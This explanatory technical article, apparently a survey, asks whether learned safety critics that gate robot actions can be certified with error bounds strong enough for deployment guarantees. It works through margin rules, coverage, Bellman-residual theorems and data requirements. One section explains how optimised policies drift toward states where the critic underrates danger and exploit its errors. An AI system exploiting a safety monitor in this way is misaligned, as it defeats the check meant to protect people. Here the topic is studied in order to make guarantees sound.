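# Can learned safety estimators be certified accurately enough to support deployment guarantees?

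## Learned safety estimators and the guarantee asked of them

A learned safety estimator is a model, usually a neural network, that predicts how much harm will follow from a situation, or how likely the situation is to end in failure. Most work on these models comes from robotics and control engineering, where the prediction is used to decide whether a machine may carry out an action that another program has proposed. Classical methods compute the dangerous situations from equations of motion, but they need a formula for failure, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must lift a bag without spilling its contents. A formula for a spill is very hard to write, but people can easily label camera images that show one, and a network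 can learn from those labels. The network will also make mistakes, and any safety guarantee for the machine depends on how large those mistakes can be and where they occur.

### States, actions and future cost

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. A *state* describes the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of every joint of a robot. An *action* is what the controller does next, and a *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. A *cost* is a number that is positive when something has gone wrong and zero otherwise. In the simplest case, it is 1 in a failure state and 0 everywhere else.

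Harm often occurs well after the action that caused it, so designers consider the sum of future costs. They usually discount this sum by multiplying the cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted sum when the system starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the system takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards.

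If a failure ends the run, Q becomes a discounted probability of failure. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which Q(s, a) is 1 if s is a failure state and otherwise γ times the average of Q at the next state and action. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a network to satisfy this equation on recorded transitions and called it a safety critic. Because of the discount, Q understates the probability of later failures. With γ = 0.99, a failure 100 steps away counts 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so a perfectly accurate value of 0.05 is compatible with an almost 14% chance of failing within those 100 steps.

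Other estimators track the worst moment of a run instead of the sum. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) starts from a function h(s) that is positive when state s violates a constraint. Q(s, a) is then the highest value h will ever reach if the controller takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible afterward, so Q ≤ 0 means a safe continuation exists. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory used to find the states from which a system can still avoid failure.

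A safety estimate has to account for an action's future consequences. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem of safety-critical control as actions that violate nothing now but lead to states from which no later action can prevent a catastrophe. For example, a car ten metres from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the crash.

### The safety critic and the gate

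A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates future cost or probability of failure from a state, or from a state and an action. A *gate* is a rule that allows an action only when the critic's estimate is on the safe side of a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues' gate removes every action whose estimated failure probability exceeds the threshold, and the policy chooses among the rest. If no actions remain, the controller takes the one with the lowest estimate, a fallback that *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) also uses. The threshold controls how cautious the policy is. In a toy navigation task with two lava pits, the policy took a long detour around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between them at 0.2.

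Control engineers call the whole arrangement a safety filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides it into a monitor that scores risk, a safe fallback policy and a rule for when to intervene. The critic serves as the monitor.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines these parts on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 degrees of freedom. The robot must walk on command while keeping its whole body out of a zone that represents the space around a person. Here h(s) is how deep the body is in the zone. The critic takes the robot's state, including a laser scan of the surroundings, and a proposed set of joint targets, and estimates the deepest intrusion that will follow. An action is acceptable when the estimate plus a margin is at most zero. Searching for acceptable actions at every step would be slow, so a second network,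 trained against the critic, corrects the proposed action directly.

In simulation, 99.95% of 4,096 runs with the learned filter stayed out of the zone, against 80.37% for a walking policy with no filter, or 2 failed runs instead of about 800. A hand-designed filter based on a simplified model of the robot's motion also reached 99.95%, but with a lower task score. Zhang and colleagues do not present their result as a guarantee. They call the critic's condition a practical safety estimate, because discounting and approximation error both make it differ from the true value. They also demonstrated the method on the physical robot, but without failure statistics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) sets a higher standard for any learned permission check, calling for evidence of calibration (whether predicted risks match observed ones), coverage (whether the evidence reaches the situations in which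 the check operates) and timing.

### Average error and worst-case error

A critic's error is commonly measured in two ways. The *sup-norm error*, or worst-case error, is the largest gap between estimate and truth over every input in a stated region. The *average error* is the root-mean-square gap (the square root of the average squared gap) under a stated distribution of inputs. Training typically minimises a squared error over recorded data, so a well-trained critic should have a low average error on similar data. The average error can never exceed the sup-norm error on the same region, but it can be far smaller.

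Suppose the test data contains 10,000 equally common states, and a critic predicts the future cost exactly on 9,999 of them. On the last one it predicts 0 where the true cost is 1. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, but its sup-norm error is 1. A test on 1,000 randomly drawn states would miss the bad state about nine times in ten.

Now suppose a gate uses this critic to screen a policy that spends half its time in the bad state. The critic is unchanged, but its mean squared error is now one half, which gives a root-mean-square error of √0.5, or about 0.71. The policy visits the bad state 5,000 times as often as the test data did, so the root-mean-square error is larger by the square root of that ratio, about 71 times. Theorists call the largest such ratio the concentrability coefficient.

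*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports a milder version of this. In its experiment, a planner steers a ball through a maze in which a block sits at a random place, visible only to a camera. One of the filters tested reads the compressed representation of a world model, a network trained to predict what happens next. It accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, close to the 2% target, but 15.3% of the actions that were hazardous because of the block, which the compression had discarded. In each of 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, one hazardous and one safe, the filter classified both scenes the same way. Training a critic further on that representation could hardly help, since its inputs for the two scenes are almost identical.

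### The margin rule

Knowing the sup-norm error gives a simple way to make the gate safe. Here Q is the true value, Q̂ is the critic's estimate, and an action is truly safe when Q ≤ 0.

1. Assume that |Q̂ − Q| ≤ e for every state and action on which the gate consults the critic.
2. One half of that inequality is Q ≤ Q̂ + e.
3. Move the threshold from 0 to −e, so that the gate accepts an action only if Q̂ ≤ −e.
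4. Every accepted action then has Q ≤ −e + e = 0, so it is truly safe.

With a critic that estimates failure probability and a tolerated risk of ε, the same steps give a threshold of ε − e.

Li and colleagues state the rule as a proposition in *Safe Score Matching* and prove a version for whole states. In that version, the gate checks whether a state still has any safe action by taking the lowest estimate among a handful of candidate actions. The candidate with the lowest estimate is an action the controller could take, so the state's true value can be no higher than that action's true value, and the same margin e suffices. By the same proposition, a gate with no margin can wrongly accept only actions whose true value lies between 0 and e.

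The algebra is easy, and all the difficulty is in step 1. Li and colleagues assume the bound e without establishing it. They say it is hard to know in general when such a bound holds, and they leave the threshold at zero in their experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues assume even more in their theorem. The critic must be exact on every state and action it evaluates, and the training data must cover everything the system later encounters. They drop both assumptions in their experiments, where a simulated four-legged robot still fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often.

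A second gap is that the rule covers only accepted actions. After a truly safe action, the next state has at least one safe action, but the gate is certain to accept it only if its true value is −2e or lower. If the gate refuses every action and the controller takes the one with the lowest estimate, the error bound ensures only that its true value is at most 2e, and a positive value is unsafe. The margin rule therefore needs a fallback that is safe for some other reason. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the fallback is to brake. They prove that a refusal keeps the system recoverable if the motion is deterministic, the fallback depends only on the state, and braking ends in a set of failure-free states that the system does not leave while it brakes.

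### One side for safety, both sides for usefulness

Step 2 used only half of the assumption. Safety requires that the critic not underestimate danger by more than e, and only on the inputs that the gate accepts. Overestimating danger can make the gate refuse a safe action, which is inconvenient but does not cause an accident. One training method, Conservative Safety Critics, uses this asymmetry by deliberately biasing risk estimates upward.

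The one-sided condition alone is too easy to meet, though. A critic that returned the highest possible danger for every input would satisfy it, but the robot would never do its job. To be useful, the critic must also never overestimate danger by more than some e′. The gate then accepts every action whose true value is −(e + e′) or lower, and the robot loses only safe actions closer to the boundary.

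Mootz and colleagues measured how large this loss can be. They set each filter's threshold to accept only a chosen share of hazardous actions, then counted the safe actions the filter refused.

| What the critic reads | 20% of hazards allowed | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's representation | 4.1% of safe actions refused | 19.5% | 30.2% | 40.2% | 66.8% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 4.4% | 11.4% | 16.1% | 20.5% | 28.0% |
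| Full true state | 5.0% | 16.3% | 25.9% | 37.7% | 60.0% |

At the 2% setting, the planner reached 39% of the reachable goals with the critic in the first row and 72% with the separate encoder, the same as with no filter. These results come from one small simulated maze, but the tradeoff is general. The lower the tolerated rate of accepting dangerous cases as safe, the more safe cases a mediocre critic rejects. Some designers also want a guarantee that limits these mistaken rejections. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the filter may override the controller only when a randomly drawn plan has at most a small, stated probability of being safe.

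### Why a policy ends up where the critic is wrong

The example with 10,000 states assumed that the policy spends half its time in the bad state. There are several reasons to expect something similar.

The simplest problem is that the critic is trained on different behaviour from what it must evaluate in use. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the runs of a cautious safety policy may include no examples of the robot grasping the bag, yet the gate must evaluate grasps. They added data from the task policy and smoothed the function that marks failure. Together, these changes raised the rate of safe task completion on a real arm from 38% to 80%. When Zhang and colleagues removed one source of varied data, the runs in which their fallback policy takes over, the average share of safe runs in a simple braking task fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between training runs.

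The gate also changes the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) studies a simulated four-legged robot with a critic that predicts falls within the next half-second. Because the robot executes corrected actions instead of the ones its policy chose, it drifts into states that ordinary training does not account for. To address this, the method penalises the policy during training for proposing actions that need correction.

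Selection adds its own bias. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the inequality behind this, known as the optimizer's curse: the expected maximum of several noisy scores is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. The option with the highest score therefore tends to be overrated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case that applies directly to a gate. An action is on the wrong side of the threshold by an amount e, and the critic's errors have mean zero and standard deviation e. The gate accepts the action about 16% of the time, and the critic's error in those cases averages 1.53e, even though its errors average zero over all actions.

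Optimisation can also move a system toward inputs that were once rare. In a worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a generator produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and a third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but an imperfect score rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the generator's usual output, the score looks informative and average quality is 0.743. Fully optimising the score selects the third output every time, which lowers average quality to 0.4.

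Repeated training can reinforce such a choice. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), describe a loop in which an ordinary reward critic overrates a poor action, the policy shifts toward it, and the next update strengthens the preference. With a gate, the incentive comes from the task reward. In Zhang and colleagues' braking task, the safe positions run from −1 to 1 but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so the trained policy moves to the edge of what the critic permits and stays there. The policy's objective does not distinguish safe actions from those the critic wrongly rates as safe. If a wrongly rated action earns more, training favours it unless the resulting failures reduce reward enough to cancel the gain.

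Exploitation is not inevitable. It depends partly on the shape of the error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is off by the same constant everywhere still ranks all options correctly, so picking the best of many samples under it does no harm. A constant error can matter for a gate, which compares the estimate with a fixed threshold, but a known constant is easy to subtract. The frequency of extreme errors also matters. In the cases that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses, optimisation stays useful while extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, and becomes useless or harmful as extreme errors become the more common of the two. Zhang and colleagues also came close to testing for exploitation directly. They froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it, and the policy stayed safe in 99.98% of runs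 in the braking task and in every run of a simulated driving task. Both problems were small and training was short, so the result shows only that a good filter can survive new optimisation pressure.

### Three different promises

"The system is safe" can mean at least three things, and they ask for different kinds of accuracy.

A *regional promise* is a guarantee that the system never fails from any starting state in a stated region. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks this as the highest of its three safety levels, above satisfying safety constraints with a stated probability and only encouraging the system to satisfy them. For a gate to support this promise, the one-sided error bound must hold for every state the system can reach and every action the gate accepts there. An average error of 0.01 does not establish this, because a single state where the bound fails can be enough to break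 the promise.

A *probability promise* says that the chance of failure stays below a stated level when starting states and conditions come from a specified distribution. Average error is useful for this kind of promise. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the average error is r, the gap exceeds e on at most a fraction r²/e² of inputs. With r = 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, the gate passes an unsafe action in at most 1% of decisions, provided those decisions come from the distribution used to measure r. Once the policy has changed and r is 0.71, the formula gives about 50, which is uninformative because a fraction can't exceed 1.

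Many training methods control expected cost rather than failure probability. Li and colleagues note that a policy can keep its average cost within budget while individual runs violate the constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the discounted cost of a run must stay under the limit with probability 1. A limit on expected cost can also bound failure probability if the cost counts unsafe steps. If the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is at most δ, the probability of any unsafe step is at most δ. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a run with fifty unsafe steps counts fifty times. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this bound and shows that discounting lets the failure probability exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ) over T steps.

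Probabilistic guarantees also depend on their assumptions and scope. Mootz and colleagues prove that their filtered system leaves the recoverable states in a single step with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the hazards met in use are exchangeable with those used for calibration, meaning that their order carries no information. They calibrated on random actions and leave the extension to a planner's actions, the change of distribution that matters, for future work. The bound also covers only one step. Summing a 2% risk over the 60 actions of an episode gives a bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

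A *rate promise* limits failures per unit of operating time over the long run. Aviation uses this form, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1B* has a section on calculating the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour. For systems that run indefinitely, a rate is usually the only practical option because, as *EigenSafe* (2025) points out, the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero unless the system can be made almost surely safe. The humanoid's controller makes 50 decisions a second, or 180,000 an hour. If each carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of failure, the robot would have about a 16% chance of failing within an hour and nearly a 99% chance within a day. A long-run rate also doesn't limit when failures happen, so a fleet may meet its target even if it has all its accidents in the first week after a software update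 and none for the following year.

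## Theorems that bound the error when the data cover the deployment

The most favourable theorems about learned critics come from offline reinforcement learning, which studies what a program can learn from a fixed log of past behaviour, with no further trials. These theorems use a quantity averaged over the log to bound the critic's error in deployment. The difficulty lies in their assumptions and in how much the error can grow between the log and deployment.

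### The Bellman residual

For a given policy, the *Bellman operator* T takes any function f of states and actions and returns another one:

Tf(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ × (average of f at the next state and action),

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost. The true value function Q is the only bounded function that T leaves unchanged. For a critic Q̂, the difference Q̂ − TQ̂ is the *Bellman residual*. Suppose a critic estimates a failure probability of 0.30 for an action with no immediate cost, but its estimates for what comes next average 0.40. With γ = 0.99, the residual is 0.30 − 0.396, or −0.096, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.

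The residual is easier to work with than the error Q̂ − Q because it involves one step of experience rather than the whole future, but a small residual can accompany a much larger error. A critic whose residual is 0.001 everywhere has an error of 0.001/(1 − γ), or 0.1 at γ = 0.99, because the discrepancies add up from step to step.

### From residual to error

Let C be the concentrability coefficient introduced earlier, using the largest ratio at any time step of deployment. If C = 100, nothing is more than 100 times as common at any step of deployment as in the data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) uses this coefficient to bound the root-mean-square error of an estimate of the best achievable value. For a critic that evaluates the deployed policy itself, the paper's argument simplifies to five steps. Let r be the critic's root-mean-square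 residual under the data.

1. Write Δ = Q̂ − Q for the error. Since Q = TQ, the error at (s, a) equals the residual at (s, a) plus γ times the average of Δ at the next state and action.
2. Averaging never increases a root-mean-square size. The error at step t of deployment is therefore at most the residual at step t plus γ times the error at step t + 1, all measured as root mean squares.
3. Repeating step 2 for the later errors leaves only residuals. The error at step t is at most the sum of γ^k times the residual at step t + k, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
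4. The mean squared residual at any step of deployment is at most C times its mean square in the data, so its root mean square is at most √C × r.
5. The powers of γ sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the error is at most √C × r/(1 − γ).

Step 1 requires a state description that contains everything relevant to the future. Only step 4 depends on coverage. If the deployed policy can reach something absent from the data, C is infinite and the bound is useless. None of the steps depends on how the designers trained the critic.

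A gate complicates the meaning of C because it applies the critic to proposed actions, including those it then rejects. The data must therefore cover both these actions and the behaviour that would follow them. Changing the gate's threshold changes what the system does next, so it can also change C.

Guaranteeing the system's average cost requires weaker data coverage than guaranteeing that individual estimates are accurate, as Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. They show that the critic's average prediction over starting states differs from the true average cost by exactly 1/(1 − γ) times the average residual over the policy's discounted visits. Because positive and negative residuals can cancel in this average, the prediction for the policy as a whole may be accurate while many individual estimates are wrong. That accuracy is little help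 to a gate, which relies on individual estimates.

### Two assumptions behind a small residual

The designer still has to make r small but cannot measure it directly from a log. TQ̂ is an average over all possible next states, while the log usually contains only one next state for each recorded state and action. If an action leads to failure or to safety with equal probability, its true value at γ = 0.99 is 0.495, but the observed outcome is worth either 0.99 or 0. A perfect critic therefore shows a mean squared discrepancy of 0.245 on this action, even though its residual is zero.

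This noise is harmless in ordinary regression because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. Here the amount depends on the candidate's estimates for the next states. Chen and Jiang point out that minimising the raw discrepancy wrongly penalises functions that vary a lot across possible next states. In a safety critic, that variation reflects the difference between outcomes that fail and those that do not.

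A simulator offers a way out, since it can draw two independent next states from the same starting point. With a log, the usual remedy is to estimate the noise by a second regression and subtract it. This works if the functions available for the second regression include TQ̂. Theorists therefore make two assumptions about the class F of functions that the training method can choose from:

- *Realizability*: the true value function Q belongs to F.
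- *Completeness*: for every function f in F, Tf also belongs to F.

Realizability fails if the critic's input leaves out something that matters, as the compressed representation did with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

Completeness is harder to judge. Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard training method, repeatedly fits a new function to Tf, where f is the function from the previous round. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which this method diverges despite infinite data, exact fitting and a function class that contains the true value function. This can happen in a system with two states and no costs, where the first state leads to the second and the second leads to itself. Suppose the class contains every function that assigns some number w to the first state and 2w to the second. Both states have a true value of 0, so the class contains the true value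 function at w = 0. If both states are equally common in the data, each round of least-squares fitting multiplies w by 6γ/5, or 1.188 at γ = 0.99. An initial error of 0.01 in the first state exceeds 1 after 27 rounds.

In regression, a designer who suspects that the function class is too small can use a larger network. Here, enlarging the class can only help realizability, but it may break completeness, because the class must also contain Tf for each added function f. Chen and Jiang show one way to obtain completeness by construction. If a designer's list of candidate models of the system includes the true one, the models' value functions and their one-step updates form suitable classes of moderate size. The designer must then assume that the true dynamics are on the list, which for a robot may be easier to discuss with engineers than whether a network class is closed under T.

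Neither assumption has to hold exactly. If either holds only approximately, the bound gains a term for the mismatch, multiplied by the same factor √C/(1 − γ) as the statistical error. More data do not reduce this mismatch term.

### How much data the bound requires

When both assumptions hold, the residual after training on n independent transitions is at most about V√(ln(|F|/δ)/n). Here V is the largest possible value (1 for a critic that estimates failure probability), |F| is the number of functions in the class, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails.

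Suppose the target error is 0.05, with C = 100 and γ = 0.99. The factor √C/(1 − γ) is 10 × 100, or 1,000, so the residual must be at most 0.00005. Its square is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, so the required number of transitions is about 400 million times the logarithm.

That figure leaves out the constant in the bound. For fitted Q-iteration, a close relative of the method above, Chen and Jiang show that the squared residual is at most 56V² ln(|F|²/δ)/(3n). With this constant, the number of samples required rises to about 7.5 billion times a logarithm that is up to twice as large as the earlier one. The method must also run for many rounds, because an error of up to γ^k remains after k rounds. At γ = 0.99, it takes 688 rounds to bring this error below 0.001.

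| C | γ | Growth factor √C/(1 − γ) | Largest residual for an error of 0.05 | Transitions, without the constant | Transitions, with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.0005 | 4 million × log | 75 million × log |
| 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.0005 | 4 million × log | 75 million × log |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 400 million × log | 7.5 billion × log |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.000005 | 40 billion × log | 750 billion × log |
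| 100 | 0.999 | 10,000 | 0.000005 | 40 billion × log | 750 billion × log |

The discount factor affects the amount of data required even more than coverage does. At 50 decisions a second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead and γ = 0.999 to about twenty. Looking ten times as far ahead requires 100 times as much data, as does making C 100 times as large.

The logarithm can be large too. A network with 10,000 parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2^160,000 settings, so ln|F| is about 111,000. With the explicit constant, the bound requires about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ transitions, which one robot recording 50 a second would take about a million years to collect. These amounts are sufficient rather than necessary, and the number of parameter settings is a crude measure of a network's complexity. A real network may reach a small error with far less data, but this theorem would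 not guarantee it.

Earlier bounds were weaker. By Chen and Jiang's account, Munos defined the concentrability coefficient in 2003 and gave finite examples in 2007 in which it stays moderate. In 2008, Munos and Szepesvári proved guarantees in which the error shrinks with n^(−1/4). At that rate, ignoring constants, reaching a residual of 0.00005 would take 1.6 × 10¹⁷ transitions. Munos and Szepesvári discussed a possible faster rate, n^(−1/2), which others reached for related methods. Chen and Jiang give a simplified proof of the faster rate for finite classes that satisfy the assumptions exactly, whereas the 2008 result also covers infinite classes.

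Importance sampling, an older approach, does not assume realizability or completeness. It estimates a new policy's average cost by reweighting whole recorded runs according to how much more likely the new policy is to produce them than the policy that collected the data. Each run's weight is a product of one probability ratio per step, so it can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Jiang and Xie give the example of a system with one state and two actions, with data from a policy that picks actions at random. If the new policy always takes the same action, a run of 100 steps can receive a weight of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰, although C is only 2. The assumptions about F make it possible to avoid this exponential growth.

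### Covering every policy or only one

So far C has described one known policy, but nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce. A guarantee made before training has to hold for every policy that training might produce, so C becomes the largest coefficient among them. Theorists call this *all-policy coverage*.

This condition is demanding. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy. Random data would cover all of them, but C would then grow with the number of positions. A problem with two actions at each of 20 steps, where every path ends in a different state, has about a million paths. If the data are spread evenly over them, each path makes up about a millionth of the data, but a policy can follow one path with certainty, so C is about a million. No other distribution of the data gives a smaller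 C. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) is more encouraging about structured problems. It defines coverability as the smallest C that any data distribution could achieve for a given system and set of policies. For a video game, coverability can depend on the number of internal game states rather than the vastly larger number of possible screen images. A designer would still have to find that distribution and collect data from it.

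All-policy coverage also requires the data to cover policies that no one would deploy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a choice between a good action that is common in the data and a bad one that is almost absent. A good policy should be easy to learn from such data, but C is large because it accounts for every policy, including the one that picks the bad action.

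*Single-policy coverage* requires only that the data cover one good policy. Learning under this weaker condition depends on *pessimism*, which means judging each option by the worst value consistent with the data. Suppose a log contains 10,000 trials of one action, with 100 failures, and five trials of another, with none. The observed failure rate is 1% for the first action and 0% for the second. The 95% upper confidence limits are about 1.2% and 45%, so a pessimistic program chooses the first action.

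Jiang and Xie extend this to whole policies. For each policy, the method keeps every function in F whose estimated residual is small enough to be consistent with the log. In terms of cost, it then takes the highest average cost that any of these functions predicts, which gives an upper bound U, and chooses the policy with the lowest U. The guarantee rests on three inequalities:

- The chosen policy's true cost is at most its own U.
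- Its U is at most the U of any comparison policy, because the method picked the lowest.
- The comparison policy's U exceeds its true cost by at most an error term that depends on its own C.

Coverage and completeness matter only for the third inequality, and only for the comparison policy. The first inequality holds with high probability for every policy under consideration, as long as F contains each policy's true value function. Sparse data can make U too high to be useful, but they don't invalidate the bound. The first inequality matters more for safety because it limits how far the method can underestimate danger, even for a policy chosen after looking at the data.

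U still limits only the average cost from the usual starting states. It also requires realizability for every policy the method considers, and computing it for neural networks is a difficult optimisation problem. Jiang and Xie note that practical versions replace this problem with ordinary training updates, which break the guarantee. Another common shortcut penalises a policy for choosing actions that differ from those in the log. This limits departures at each step, but they compound over a run. If the new policy is at most 1.05 times as likely as the old one to take each action, a run of 100 steps can still be about 130 times as likely under the new policy.

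*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for problems with a finite number of states, about SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) transitions suffice for pessimism, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. S is the number of states, C measures how poorly the data cover a single optimal policy, and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of that policy. With 1,000 states, C = 100, γ = 0.99 and an allowed shortfall of 5% of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 4 billion transitions. The earlier guarantee for the same kind of algorithm required 10,000 times as many.

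### A bound at every point

The margin rule and the regional promise need a bound on the worst-case error, which the derivation above can provide. We can bound the error at a particular state and action by imagining a deployment that always starts there. If the data contain that pair with frequency μ, the ratio is 1/μ. For a bound that holds everywhere, C becomes 1 divided by the frequency of the rarest pair. This is at least the total number of state-action pairs, and in a continuous space it is infinite, because any exact point has probability zero.

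The conversion from average to worst-case error can't be improved in general, because the earlier critic that was wrong in one state out of 10,000 matches it exactly. Its average error was 0.01 and its worst-case error was 1, which equals √10,000 × 0.01.

The data can cover every state-action pair when the problem is finite and a simulator can start from any state. The designer samples m next states for each of the N pairs, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated system. For a given policy, the error at every pair is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest sampling error in a one-step average. At γ = 0.99, by a standard concentration inequality, an m of about 2 million times ln(2N/δ) is enough to estimate the failure probability to within 0.05 at every pair, with probability at least 1 − δ.

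Azar, Munos and Kappen improved on this kind of argument in 2013. They proved that a total of about N/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, is enough to estimate the optimal values to within ε at every state-action pair. They also proved a matching lower bound. At γ = 0.99, with an error of 5% of the largest possible value, the formula gives about 40,000 samples per pair. A small finite problem can therefore have a worst-case guarantee, but a robot has too many pairs. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid has 29 joints, and dividing each joint's position and speed into only ten intervals gives 10⁵⁸ states before counting actions.

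In a continuous space, bounding the error at every point requires an assumption that lets nearby data stand in for missing data. Chen and Qi (2022), in *On Well-posedness and Minimax Optimal Rates of Nonparametric Q-function Estimation*, assume that the value function is smooth. They prove that if it has p bounded derivatives and the states and actions together have d dimensions, no estimator's worst-case error over all such functions can shrink faster than (log n/n)^(p/(2p + d)), and that an estimator built from splines or wavelets reaches this rate when 2p > d. Ordinary regression has the same rate, so in this respect learning long-term values is no harder than fitting a curve to noisy measurements.

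With four dimensions and three derivatives, the exponent is 0.3, so reducing the error tenfold takes more than 2,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times in the finite-class bound on average error. The humanoid has 58 state variables and 29 joint targets, which make 87 dimensions even without its laser scan. The condition 2p > d would then require the value function to have more than 43 derivatives. This much smoothness is implausible because a foot striking the ground can abruptly change the robot's future.

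Chen and Qi also assume that the data density stays above a positive minimum throughout the region. A log from a careful operator violates this assumption if it has no examples from the dangerous part of the region. Their result is also a rate rather than a numerical bound. Its constant depends on the minimum density, the degree of smoothness and the discount, with a factor of order (1 − γ)^(−3), which is a million at γ = 0.99. A designer who does not know the constant cannot use the rate to calculate the number e that the margin rule needs.

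Jiang and Xie describe pessimistic value iteration, a method that attaches an uncertainty b(s, a) to each estimate. When the estimates are of cost, the method adds b to them, and with high probability the result is at least the true cost of the learned policy at every state and action. A gate could use b in place of a uniform margin, so that it is stricter where b is larger. If the critic is a weighted sum of known features, b depends on whether the data contain similar combinations of features, so it can be small even at points that never appear in the log. The theorem requires T to map every function, including those outside F, to a weighted sum of the same features. This holds only if the system's costs and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Designers of neural critics sometimes compute b from the network's last layer, but the guarantee does not cover that method.

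### Learning under a cost limit from logged data

Recent work applies these ideas to safety constraints. The task is to use a log to learn a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its expected discounted cost below a limit. A common approach subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the current policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Each adjustment needs an estimate of the current policy's cost. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) explains that policies partway through training may do things the log does not cover, so their cost estimates are unreliable even if the log would have covered the final policy well. The method then needs something close to all-policy coverage.

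Their algorithm, PDOCRL, avoids those estimates. It searches for weights that make the distribution of logged states and actions match that of a good policy, and estimates reward and cost from the weighted log. With single-policy coverage and the right function classes, it finds a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the cost limit, using a number of samples that grows as 1/ε² for accuracy ε. Earlier methods with single-policy guarantees required the data distribution or a reference policy to be known. On standard simulated benchmarks, PDOCRL was competitive with strong existing methods.

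The coverage assumption requires that C be finite for an optimal policy and that the designer know an upper bound on it. But C depends on where the optimal policy would take the system, which the designer is using the log to find out. Whether anyone can measure C from data is a separate problem. There are also proofs that assumptions of this kind cannot simply be dropped.

Ko and colleagues state their constraint on the discounted cost multiplied by (1 − γ), which is a kind of average per step. At γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.0005 on that scale equals 0.05 in total discounted cost. If failure has a cost of 1 and ends the run, this is five percentage points of discounted failure probability. The guarantee is also an average over runs of the learned policy. It supports a limit on expected cost, but it does not bound the critic's error in any particular state, so it cannot be used to set the margin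 for a gate.

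## Theorems on what logged data cannot determine

The bounds in the previous section rely on completeness, which few designers can verify. Several theorems show that a better training method can't remove this requirement. Their proofs construct two systems that have very different true values but produce the same or nearly the same log. The log lacks the information needed to tell them apart, so faster computers and better algorithms don't help. Most of these theorems concern rewards, but they also apply to safety critics because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

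### Two states and unlimited data

*A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with two states. State A always leads to state B at no cost, and B always leads back to itself at an unknown cost of c per step. The true values are c/(1 − γ) for B and γc/(1 − γ) for A. The critic estimates each state's value by multiplying one number, called the state's feature, by a weight w that training must find. The feature is γ for A and 1 for B, so the estimates are γw and w. Setting w = c/(1 − γ) makes both exactly right, so realizability holds.

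Suppose the log contains only transitions from A. The Bellman equation there requires the estimate for A to equal the immediate cost plus γ times the estimate for B, or γw = 0 + γw, which holds for every w. At γ = 0.99, a critic with w = 0 assigns both states a value of 0, meaning harmless, while a critic with w = 1 assigns A a value of 0.99. Both have zero residual on every transition in the log, and more such transitions would not distinguish them.

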